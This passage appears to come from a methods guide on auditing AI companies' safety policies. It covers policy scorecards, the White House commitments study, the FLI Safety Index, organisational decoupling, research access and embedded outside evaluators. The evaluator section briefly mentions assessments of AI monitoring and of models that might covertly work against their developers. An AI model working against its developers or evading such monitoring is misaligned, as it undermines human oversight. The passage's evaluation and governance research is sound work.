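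Each criterion is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and firm wording such as "we will" earns more than tentative wording such as "we may consider". On external audit, G42 scored 90 for promising annual external audits of its compliance with the policy. Anthropic scored 75 because it promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to procedure, so the reviewers would not assess whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI scored 50 for promising outside checks of its security and safeguards but not an audit of whether it follows the policy. Cohere scored 25, mainly for having outsiders try to break into its systems, and Microsoft scored 10 for a general remark about the value of external review.

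Stelling and colleagues then took weighted averages within four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process) and counted each area as a quarter of the total score. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The median for governance was 20, although METR had found some form of accountability in every policy, so most of the accountability measures METR counted must be fairly weak.

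They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. This helps answer the complaint that the criteria demand the impossible, since some competitor has already put each of those provisions in writing. The figure is probably a little too high, though, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion also picks out the cases where the scorers were too generous, and nobody has shown that all these provisions would work together in one company. Some criteria had no provision to copy. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, because none had promised it.

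Small differences in the totals mean little. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25 to 50 would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes to Google DeepMind's scores would put it ahead of Meta. One researcher gave the first scores in three of the areas and another did so for governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, but nobody rescored the policies from scratch, so it is hard to know how often another scorer would make such changes. SaferAI had also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check their reasoning for G42 line by line.

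### What a low score can mean

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored zero for internal audit. A zero means only that the company's safety policy did not promise internal audits of how it handles AI risk. The company may do no such audits, or may do them without saying so publicly. Companies the size of Amazon and Meta probably have internal auditors, and those auditors may well look at AI risk.

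Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong practices and sparse documents, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. They reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly. This is a good defence if the aim is to find out what outsiders can hold a company to, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which company is safest. The scores also don't measure the quality of a company's promises, so a company that sets its capability thresholds far too high can still score well for having thresholds.

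The choice of documents can also change a ranking. AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that considered more than the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments, where Meta was more explicit about how a catastrophe might unfold and about monitoring its models after release. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but an article that quotes either as a ranking of "safety" leaves out what was measured, which readers need to know to interpret it.

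### Checking whether companies kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments predate most of the safety policies and cover more subjects, from protecting model weights to watermarking images, but they raise the same problem of verification. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen companies had done to meet them by the end of 2024.

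Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company got a point if material it had released itself gave enough evidence that it met the indicator. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent). The average was 53 per cent.

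Companies promised, for example, to protect model weights by keeping them in "an appropriately secure environment", setting up "a robust insider threat detection program", and limiting access to people whose jobs require it. To score companies on this commitment, Wang and colleagues made each of these promises an indicator and wrote a rule for what would satisfy it.

| Indicator | What earns the point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
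|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Controls that specifically protect weights; general cybersecurity is not enough | 1: built secure research environments that protect weights | 1: described two-party controls and other measures for weights |
| Insider threats | A detection programme that covers the company's models or AI services | 0: no evidence found | 1: safety policy indicates an insider risk programme |
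| Limited access | Access to weights only for staff whose role requires it; limits on data or code are not enough | 1: built a service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights | 0: safety policy discusses access tools but does not mention weights specifically |
| Score | | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the same score but fall short on different items. Anthropic lost its point over wording, and could have earned it by adding a few words to its policy without changing its security. It gained a point for insider threats, but the evidence that it had kept that promise came from a document in which it made others. Researchers who study conduct through company documents will often have to rely on such evidence. They should at least mark which points rest on a description of something the company has done and which rest on a statement of policy.

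Two team members independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent, before the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But if each scorer awarded the point about half the time, as in the final scores, they would agree on about half the pairs by chance. On that assumption, Krippendorff's alpha is roughly 0.51, well below the 0.667 minimum. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to protect children. Discussing every disputed pair improved the final scores, but a different team could easily have settled some of those pairs the other way.

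The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the others. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for at most seven of the roughly 33 percentage points between the groups. The large remaining difference may have little to do with the promises. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, and they would surely have advertised those anyway.

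### How missing evidence becomes a score

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found inadequate published evidence or none at all. They disclose this and note that the companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. A zero therefore means "not publicly demonstrated", but readers will tend to take it as "not done", especially once it is averaged with other scores.

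A researcher can see how much depends on this rule by working out a range for each company. Adobe scored 11 of 30, or 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain ten of its nineteen zeros only by saying that they found no relevant evidence. If Adobe had done all ten things, it would have scored 70 per cent. OpenAI has only one such zero, so its range runs from 83 to 87 per cent. The low scores are much less certain than the high ones, and a ranking doesn't show this difference.

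When a commitment did not apply to a company, the company usually received full points for it. Anthropic, for example, made no models that produce images or audio, so it received all four points for watermarking by default, as did several other companies. With these default points included, watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92 per cent. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84 per cent.

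Wang and colleagues, who do not consider Palantir a developer of frontier models, score it inconsistently. Their detailed table gives it full marks by default for protecting model weights, but elsewhere they list it among the eleven companies with zero. As a result, they report two averages for this commitment, 23 per cent with Palantir's three points and 17 per cent without them. Leaving out every commitment that does not apply and dividing by the number that do would have been cleaner.

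A method like this can rarely detect a broken promise. Wang and colleagues excluded outside sources, and where a company's actions pointed in different directions, they counted the favourable ones. They did this to hold every company to the same minimum standard. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although, as they note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A study of compliance would do better with at least three codes: evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that the company broke it, and no evidence either way.

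### Combining public evidence, a questionnaire and expert judgement

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by asking the companies. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and has a panel of experts grade them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition, relying mainly on public policies, research, reporting and disclosures, with the survey as a supplement. The indicators fall into six domains, three of which appear in the table.

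| Company | Overall score (0 to 4.3) | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F | F | Yes |
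| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | F | No |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI fell 0.02 short of keeping its old grade. The institute's own table is also a safer source for the scores than news coverage. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a news agency report, swaps Z.ai and DeepSeek.

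The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps companies with better practices are more willing to answer questions about them, or perhaps answering gives reviewers evidence that they lack for the other companies. The results cannot separate these explanations. The scores also don't divide the two groups sharply, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not. The institute could test the second explanation by having some reviewers grade the companies without seeing the answers. Participation has not grown since the previous edition, when five of the eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025).

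Each overall grade combines promises with conduct. The safety frameworks domain mostly covers what companies have promised, and the current harms domain covers what their models do, so the domain grades are more useful for studying safety policies. Meta is well behind Google DeepMind overall but close to it on safety frameworks, which fits Stelling and colleagues' explanation of their own ranking. The reviewers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause, which is a criticism of policy texts. None of the grades certifies how safely a particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out.

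Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views could lower all the grades, but it is less clear why they would change the order of the companies. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the letter grades.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source work. Customers can download Mistral's models and decide how to adapt and deploy them, and they "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". Mistral added that letting a handful of companies privately decide what is safe for everyone else is also a risk.

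The objection is partly valid. A developer that releases its weights cannot monitor or cut off users the way a company selling access through its own servers can, so criteria designed around such controls will count against it. But Z.ai and Alibaba also produce open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. A company that releases weights can still publish a safety policy, and Mistral had promised one at the Seoul summit. The company also did not answer the survey, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the news agency AFP that his staff had contacted it "many, many times". Mistral may have good practices that it has not disclosed, but its statement gives no examples that a reviewer could check.

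### Decoupling or poor disclosure

When outsiders can see a company's promises but not its practice, they may suspect that the policy is for show. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a theory of how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because the outside world expects them, and that this brings legitimacy and support whether or not the rules help with the work. When the rules get in the way, the organisation can keep them on display while its staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and the term now refers to a lasting gap between the formal rules an organisation displays and what it does. Decoupling can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because managers can assume in good faith that others are following the rules and avoid looking too closely.

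Decoupling and poor disclosure look the same from outside, but an auditor with confidential access should be able to distinguish them. NVIDIA, for example, promises regular safety drills in its policy. Suppose a researcher finds no public report of one. If NVIDIA holds drills and doesn't publicise them, the auditor should find dates, names of participants and a list of problems. If the promise is decoupled from practice, the auditor might find a written procedure but no drills, or drills that never led to any changes. A researcher who knows only that there is no public report should not choose between these explanations.

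To show decoupling rather than a single lapse, a researcher would need to find the same gap between promise and practice at several releases while the promise stayed in place. Stelling and colleagues report, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its policy to share evaluation results. This is good evidence of one broken promise, though a careful researcher would first check which version of the policy applied, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and xAI replaced its draft policy with a final one in August.

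Approval records are harder to interpret, because a review board that has approved every model might be a formality or might have seen only models that deserved approval. Cases in which test results gave the board a reason to object are more informative. Evidence that the company accepted a loss or delay to follow its policy is also valuable. If internal records show that a release slipped by a month because the board was not satisfied, the policy affected what the company did as well as any legitimacy it provided.

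Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection or make it ceremonial. The lack of any promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports fits this, but it is weak evidence because companies also have security and commercial reasons to control what evaluators publish.

### When keeping a promise leaves no public trace

Some promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has kept a promise to publish a model card with each release. But if it promises that a review group will approve each new model before staff start using it, outsiders normally can't tell whether the review was thorough, cursory or skipped. This kind of promise matters because a model may be dangerous before it is released.

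How much an absence of evidence proves depends on how likely the evidence would be if the company had kept its promise. In terms of odds:

odds that the promise was kept, given no public trace = prior odds × P(no trace if kept) ÷ P(no trace if broken)

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher starts with even odds that a company kept each of two promises, one to publish model cards and one to hold an internal review. If the company kept its promise to publish model cards, the researcher will nearly always find one, so suppose the chance of finding none is 5 per cent if it kept the promise and 100 per cent if it did not. Finding no card then lowers the probability that it kept the promise from 50 per cent to about 5. For the internal review, suppose the chance of finding no public trace is 95 per cent if the company held one and 100 per cent if it did not. Finding no trace then lowers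 the probability only from 50 per cent to about 49. Scoring both promises as zero would hide this difference in the evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the White House commitments. Companies have a strong reason to advertise a reward for reporting flaws in their models, since it works only if outsiders know about it, but they have good reasons not to disclose how they guard against insiders. A score of zero for rewards is therefore much stronger evidence of inaction than a zero for insider threats, though Wang and colleagues gave both the same weight.

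The researcher should code the promise of an internal review as "not observable" and leave it out of any average. The researcher should then work out exactly what would count as a breach. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the policy also lets the company's leaders decide without the group. Proof that the group was left out of a decision therefore might not show a breach, and the researcher would also need to know whether the leaders had used that exception.

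Inside the company, a genuine review should leave a report on the model, a dated approval, and a log showing when staff first got access. An auditor could compare the last two to check whether approval came before access. The procedure-only review that Anthropic promised would be enough for this, although it would not establish whether the company's reviewers had asked sensible questions. The confidential summaries that large developers send to California may also contain some of the relevant information.

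Without such access, a researcher can still ask the company on what date staff first used a named model, when the review ended, and who approved it. These questions are better than "Do you review models before internal use?", because a company can answer yes to that without committing to anything. The company may decline to answer, which would prove little because it could have several reasons for refusing. But any dates it does give can be compared with records that come out later.

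## Getting access to a guarded company, and working without it

A researcher who wants to see a company's internal records, or talk to the people who wrote them, should expect to negotiate for as long as the study lasts. Access requires separate permissions to talk to particular people, read particular documents, use particular methods and publish particular material. Different people in the company grant these permissions and can later withdraw them. Anyone with that power is a gatekeeper, including the chief executive, a lawyer or the assistant who answers the phone.

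Approval from senior staff doesn't guarantee cooperation from the people below them. In *The Problem of Access*, a chapter on security research, Belcher and Martin recall that US military officers let Belcher observe training exercises at two bases in Indiana. But the contractor running the exercises was unsure how far he could take part, and the Iraqi and Afghan refugees it employed as role players were reluctant to talk to him. Similarly, a researcher studying an AI developer could easily have a signed agreement with the policy team but find that engineers don't know whether they may answer questions. It helps to keep a dated log of every permission, since a finding may depend on what the researcher could see in a particular month.

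### Nine strategies, applied to an AI developer

In *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations*, Monahan and Fisher describe nine strategies, drawn mainly from their fieldwork on hospitals, companies that run drug trials, and "fusion centers", where US security agencies pool intelligence. Most of the strategies could work at an AI developer, though they are better for reaching individual employees than for watching a decision being made.

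One suggestion is to attend industry conferences, where technology companies pay staff to talk to strangers at booths. These staff often know people in other organisations and will pass on their names, and the researcher can then mention who made the referral. AI developers send researchers and policy staff to many conferences, so this is an easy way to meet them. The few executives who approve a safety policy are harder to find there, and anyone speaking on stage will probably keep to what the company has already published.

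A researcher can also find employees' names and cold-call them. Fisher had repeatedly failed to get past one large corporation's phone menu when she saw an advertisement picturing its vice presidents. The company treated her differently once she asked for the right one by name. Names are easy to find at AI developers because their staff sign research papers and argue about policy online. However, an employee called about an unpublished decision may well have to refer the caller to the press office. Monahan and Fisher keep following up until the person agrees or explicitly declines. Such persistence seems fair with an official spokesperson but could put unreasonable pressure on a junior employee.

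The third strategy, communicating legitimacy, means mentioning a university affiliation, a respected funder or experience in the field. This should help at AI developers, where many staff have worked in universities. But Monahan and Fisher found that people often read a researcher's publications before replying, to judge whether they share the researcher's politics. A researcher who has published a critical count of unannounced policy changes can't hide it, and might as well send it with the request.

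Monahan and Fisher avoid the word "ethics" with drug-trial companies and "privacy" with fusion centers, because people there hear those words as accusations. They ask about informed consent or data sharing instead. At an AI developer, asking "How do you prepare a revision?" should get a fuller answer than asking "Why did you weaken your commitments?", provided the researcher is honest about the purpose of the study. Fisher also calmed fears about trade secrets by promising not to collect details of particular drugs. A similar promise would be harder to keep at an AI developer, because a ruling that a model has reached a capability threshold rests on confidential test results. Promising to conceal the company's identity would also help little, because only twelve companies publish safety policies and a few details would identify it.

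The least promising strategy is the barely announced visit. The researcher tells a reluctant organisation that they will be in town for two days, calls repeatedly, and if nobody replies, announces when they will arrive. Monahan and Fisher say that this has never failed them. It might get a researcher coffee with an employee in San Francisco, but it is a bad way to approach a company's offices in 2026. An uninvited stranger could alarm people now that someone has thrown a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an attack Qureshi mentions in introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun.

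Indirect access, through outsiders who know the organisation, is much more useful. Monahan and Fisher got into more than a dozen hospitals, but vendors of hospital tracking systems described twice as many to them. For an AI developer, such outsiders include former employees, outside evaluators, security contractors and officials who deal with the company. Many will have signed confidentiality agreements, and each has seen only part of the company.

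Researchers can use freedom of information requests, some of which take years, to get records of a private company's dealings with government, but not the company's own files. Belcher and Martin point out that in the US a contractor's own procedures are exempt, while government agencies can release its contracts, often with the payments blacked out. A researcher could therefore ask an agency for its contract with an AI developer, but not for the minutes of the meeting at which the company changed its policy.

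Researchers face the fewest obstacles when they combine data from the internet, because anyone can read company filings, mailing lists, blogs and old web pages. They can learn a lot about a policy's text from such material, as Zhu's corpus of policy versions shows, but much less about who argued for a change.

The ninth strategy is to approach several organisations at once, because waiting for one answer can take months. Monahan and Fisher stagger the first contacts to improve their pitch as they go. There are few frontier AI developers and staff move between them, so word of a clumsy request may spread. The companies that agree may also differ from those that refuse, which limits what a researcher can say about the industry.

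### The price of entry

Organisations often want something in exchange for access. Researchers have given lectures, written reports and grant proposals, analysed data and worked as interns. Monahan and Fisher accept that these arrangements have benefits, but warn that staff may not know which conversations count as research and that the organisation may claim ownership of the results. Researchers may also start to censor themselves, or the organisation may co-opt the project for its own purposes.

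The obvious favour a researcher can do an AI developer is to help with its safety policy. But a researcher who comments on a draft becomes part of the process they came to study, and may find it awkward to criticise the wording later. SaferAI was in a similar position when it scored G42's policy after helping to write it, though it disclosed the connection. Refusing to help can also be wrong, since a researcher who notices a serious gap in a safeguard can hardly stay silent just to avoid influencing the policy. The sensible course is to point out the gap, record the advice and its date, and analyse any resulting change separately.

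Companies tend to use a standard non-disclosure agreement, often one they wrote for clients, and it may forbid researchers from publishing their findings. Monahan and Fisher have signed such agreements on the condition that the company's lawyers also sign a memorandum, written by the researchers, describing the study and the access it needs.

Some researchers let the organisation review their drafts. Monahan and Fisher have never agreed to this, but they advise researchers who do to set a deadline after which the work may be published, and to let the organisation request only corrections for accuracy. Without the deadline, a company could block publication by not replying. Researchers would also be wise to secure the right to tell readers that the company reviewed the text and what kinds of material it asked to remove.

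### How organisations shape research they have approved

In *Organization-driven research*, Kärgel (2026) shows how much an organisation can influence a study after agreeing to it. Her original subject was destructive obedience at work, meaning compliance with authoritarian orders that raise moral, ethical or legal concerns. She interviewed 64 people in German-speaking countries: 21 in the police, 21 in the military and 22 in university hospitals. She recruited 33 through formal requests and 31 through informal channels, such as notices in union newsletters. She had also planned a role-play, which the organisations approved.

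The organisations then controlled whom she met, how people understood her topic and which methods she could use. One military gatekeeper sent her a finished schedule of interviews, and everyone she met through it was a high-ranking man in a leadership role. At a police station, a senior officer greeted her by saying that policemen who simply follow orders were outdated. His superior had given him her research outline without her knowledge. The role-play never got beyond trial sessions. The police stopped replying after she sent them details of it, a hospital team replaced her scenarios with one of its own, and military gatekeepers pressed for a standardised survey, which never took place.

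People Kärgel reached through formal channels, especially subordinates, tended to give short, guarded answers. Some participants asked whether their supervisor would see what they said. Those she reached informally were more critical and described unjust punishments and pressure to harm others. Kärgel explains this as impression management, in which an organisation anticipates damage to its reputation and tries to control how outsiders see it.

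This is plausible, but the difference between channels may partly reflect who volunteered. People who answer a notice in a union newsletter may do so because they have a grievance. One participant, who was in a legal dispute, told Kärgel they had come forward to share their story of bullying. The informal accounts therefore aren't necessarily more typical. Kärgel also worked alone and developed the concept from difficulties in her own fieldwork. She warns against mistaking ordinary disorganization for strategy. One police contact blamed an office move for a long silence, and that may have been true.

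AI developers are less hierarchical than an army, and Kärgel leaves open whether her findings apply to looser organisations. Her advice to reach participants by several routes still makes sense. A researcher should note who arranged each interview and compare the groups. If every employee chosen by the communications team describes a revision as a clarification, and every former employee describes it as a retreat, the disagreement might reflect how the researcher found these people as much as what happened.

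### Studying a company from outside

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study powerful people and institutions as well as the poor. Part of her case was democratic, since citizens can't hold institutions to account without knowing how they work. Her argument gives researchers a good reason to ask who at an AI company decides how much risk everyone else will bear, but it doesn't get them access to the meetings where those decisions are made.

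Hugh Gusterson had the same difficulty studying nuclear weapons scientists, because he could not observe them in their laboratories. Monahan and Fisher recount that he joined them in churches, hiking groups and bars, befriended some of them, and read activists' accounts, media coverage and specialised journals. He called this "polymorphous engagement", meaning  interacting with people at many scattered sites and collecting data from many kinds of source.

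Sun has done something similar with AI researchers. She told Qureshi in June 2026 that she had held off-the-record conversations of about an hour with staff at frontier developers, some of them friends, and had also talked to people in the industry at conferences and on walks. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea. This kind of work can show what staff fear and take for granted, and so which arguments for changing a policy might have sounded reasonable to them. It is weak evidence about any particular change. A researcher who talked to Anthropic's engineers might learn how they felt about losing the promise to pause, but most of them were presumably absent when the company's leaders made the decision. Readers also can't check remarks from anonymous sources.

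*Algorithms as culture* offers outsiders tactics that don't depend on "access". Nick Seaver, the anthropologist who wrote it, studied the makers of music recommendation systems. He calls one tactic scavenging. In a passage quoted on the blog inkdroid, he describes hearing industry gossip from engineers off the record and comparing it with press releases and their social media posts. Some interviewees kept to the company line at first and spoke more openly after several interviews. In Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), he also recommends hackathons and conferences, where conversations take place outside the company.

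For a policy revision, the scraps might be an executive's answer at a conference in March, a job advertisement for a compliance officer in April and a changed paragraph in May. Together they could help show when the company changed its mind, but not how much each reason mattered. Seaver says that secrecy matters less to a researcher who wants to understand a lasting culture than to one who wants the exact configuration of an algorithm at one moment. A single policy decision is much more like the configuration, so scavenging works less well for it than for the attitudes around it.

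A company's press office can provide a little more information. When Obsolete asked Anthropic about its dropped promise to define the fourth tier of safeguards in advance, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the revision of October 2024. A researcher can learn the company's official position and a date to investigate from this reply, but not who proposed dropping the promise or whether anyone objected.

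### What a refusal can show

Researchers can sometimes learn from being turned away. Belcher and Martin treat delays, silences and denials as evidence of how an institution works. When Martin sought access to a family detention facility in Pennsylvania, county and federal officials each said they lacked the authority to grant it. Families and attorneys described the same confusion, so she could reasonably conclude that it was part of how the system ran. If an AI developer's policy team refers a question about a threshold to the lawyers, and the lawyers refer it back, responsibility for the threshold may be just as unclear.

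Fisher had unusually good evidence about what refusals meant. She interviewed healthy volunteers who had taken part in drug trials at many clinics, including some that had refused her access. The volunteers generally had the most complaints about the clinics that had refused her. She could learn this only because the volunteers were a source independent of the clinics.

A researcher whose only evidence is a refusal must also consider mundane explanations. Belcher and Martin suggest that an appearance of secrecy can come from busy officials, inaction or a lack of clear policy, as well as from a wish to hide disagreements. Both have gained access to facilities that refused their colleagues, and have been refused by others that let colleagues in, so the answer may depend on who handles the request.

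A refusal is more informative when researchers can compare it with other responses, from the same company or from others. If a company declines every academic request, one more refusal reveals almost nothing. But if it talks freely about its safety tests and stops only when someone asks who approved a revision, the refusal shows that the subject is sensitive, though not why. Researchers can ask several companies the same question in the same words, record each reply and stated reason, and try again some months later. Another reason not to treat silence as guilt is that no response could clear a company if researchers count refusal as concealment and cooperation as image management.

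### The case for and against covert research

When open approaches fail, a researcher could take a job at the company and study it secretly. Monahan and Fisher doubt that such deception could ever be fully ethical, but they allow that it may sometimes be necessary, provided that the research meets a vital social need, other approaches have failed or are likely to fail, and an ethics board approves. Research on frontier AI developers arguably meets the first condition, since these companies' decisions affect people who never agreed to the risk. A hidden observer would also see how people behave when they don't think an outsider is watching. It's fair to ask why consent rules, which protect vulnerable people from researchers, should shield some of the world's richest companies.

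The trouble with this last argument is that a covert researcher deceives individual colleagues, who have much less power than the company. Staff already have reason to be nervous. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report from October, says OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. People who had unknowingly confided in a covert researcher might also come under suspicion.

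Monahan and Fisher's practical objections are also strong. The people studied will probably find out, and they may sue the researcher or complain to the university. The company may then turn away all later researchers. At an AI developer, the researcher would also break a confidentiality agreement at a company that is probably looking for insiders who might steal model weights. And a new recruit is unlikely to attend the meetings where executives revise the safety policy. Risking this much harm for so little gain is very hard to justify, so the case for secretly joining an AI developer is weak.

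Monahan and Fisher note that some ethics boards count even the observation of public behaviour as covert research, so a researcher who plans to use conference talks as data should get ethics approval first.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. The evaluators' job is to assess safety, not to do social science, but they could see things that no academic is likely to see. How much they can disclose depends on terms the companies have since negotiated with each evaluator.

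Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

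The same post announced that Anthropic had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings, but kept one over the findings of evaluators on its lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

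OpenAI's first arrangement was more restrictive. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

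| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Announced October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced November 2026, for four months |
| People | Six | One from each organisation | Six |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal code and documentation, with an escort and on company devices | Data, code and models relevant to four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers |
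| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Some technical staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others |
| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices | A broad summary | Two reports |
| Company's control | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance, which METR may publicly criticise | Redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo may explain |

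The companies choose the evaluators in every case. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and aren't chosen by the banks.

Apollo's rules on conversations with staff matter most to anyone studying decisions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that an executive had overruled a safety finding, and Apollo had no other proof, it could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

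Apollo may also have trouble hearing such a story in the first place. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These restrictions are the kinds of control Kärgel describes, although OpenAI also has real secrets to protect, and Apollo has told readers about the restrictions.

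Under the terms announced so far, OpenAI's assessors will learn mostly about models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their subjects as models that might covertly work against their developers, models' internals during training, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and tests of alignment after training. None of these covers how OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework or who can override the Safety Advisory Group. The assessors might notice a policy decision, but they would have trouble publishing an employee's account of it.

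METR's position at Anthropic is better. Because METR can report on the company's practices, it could check whether staff follow the safety policy. It might also see drafts of a revision, if risk assessment teams can. But the advice of Anthropic's lawyers is off limits, and they have probably reviewed any revision that has to satisfy California's law. METR also helped invent this kind of policy and had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so a researcher should treat it as a participant in the field as well as a witness.

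According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR says its report will describe the scope and limits of its work. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. If Anthropic agrees, METR could ask who approved the last revision of the policy, who objected, and which test results they had seen. These questions would add little work, and no published scope yet includes them.

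## Interviews and the testimony of insiders

People who took part in a policy revision may know things the company never wrote down, such as which options it rejected, who objected, whether an executive's remark ended a proposal before it reached a draft, and what a clause was for. For example, Google DeepMind cut "can or" from "can or has been used" in its threshold for AI research. The change may have been meant to narrow the threshold or only to fix an awkward sentence. A researcher can't tell which from the published text and would have to ask the people who drafted it.

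The Washington Post obtained this kind of information in July 2024. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, described a "fallback plan" that he had agreed on with company leaders before GPT-4o launched. If the final tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested.

Interviews are much less reliable for dates, numbers and exact wording. Researchers do best to establish these from documents first and save the interview for what the documents leave out.

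### Choosing whom to interview

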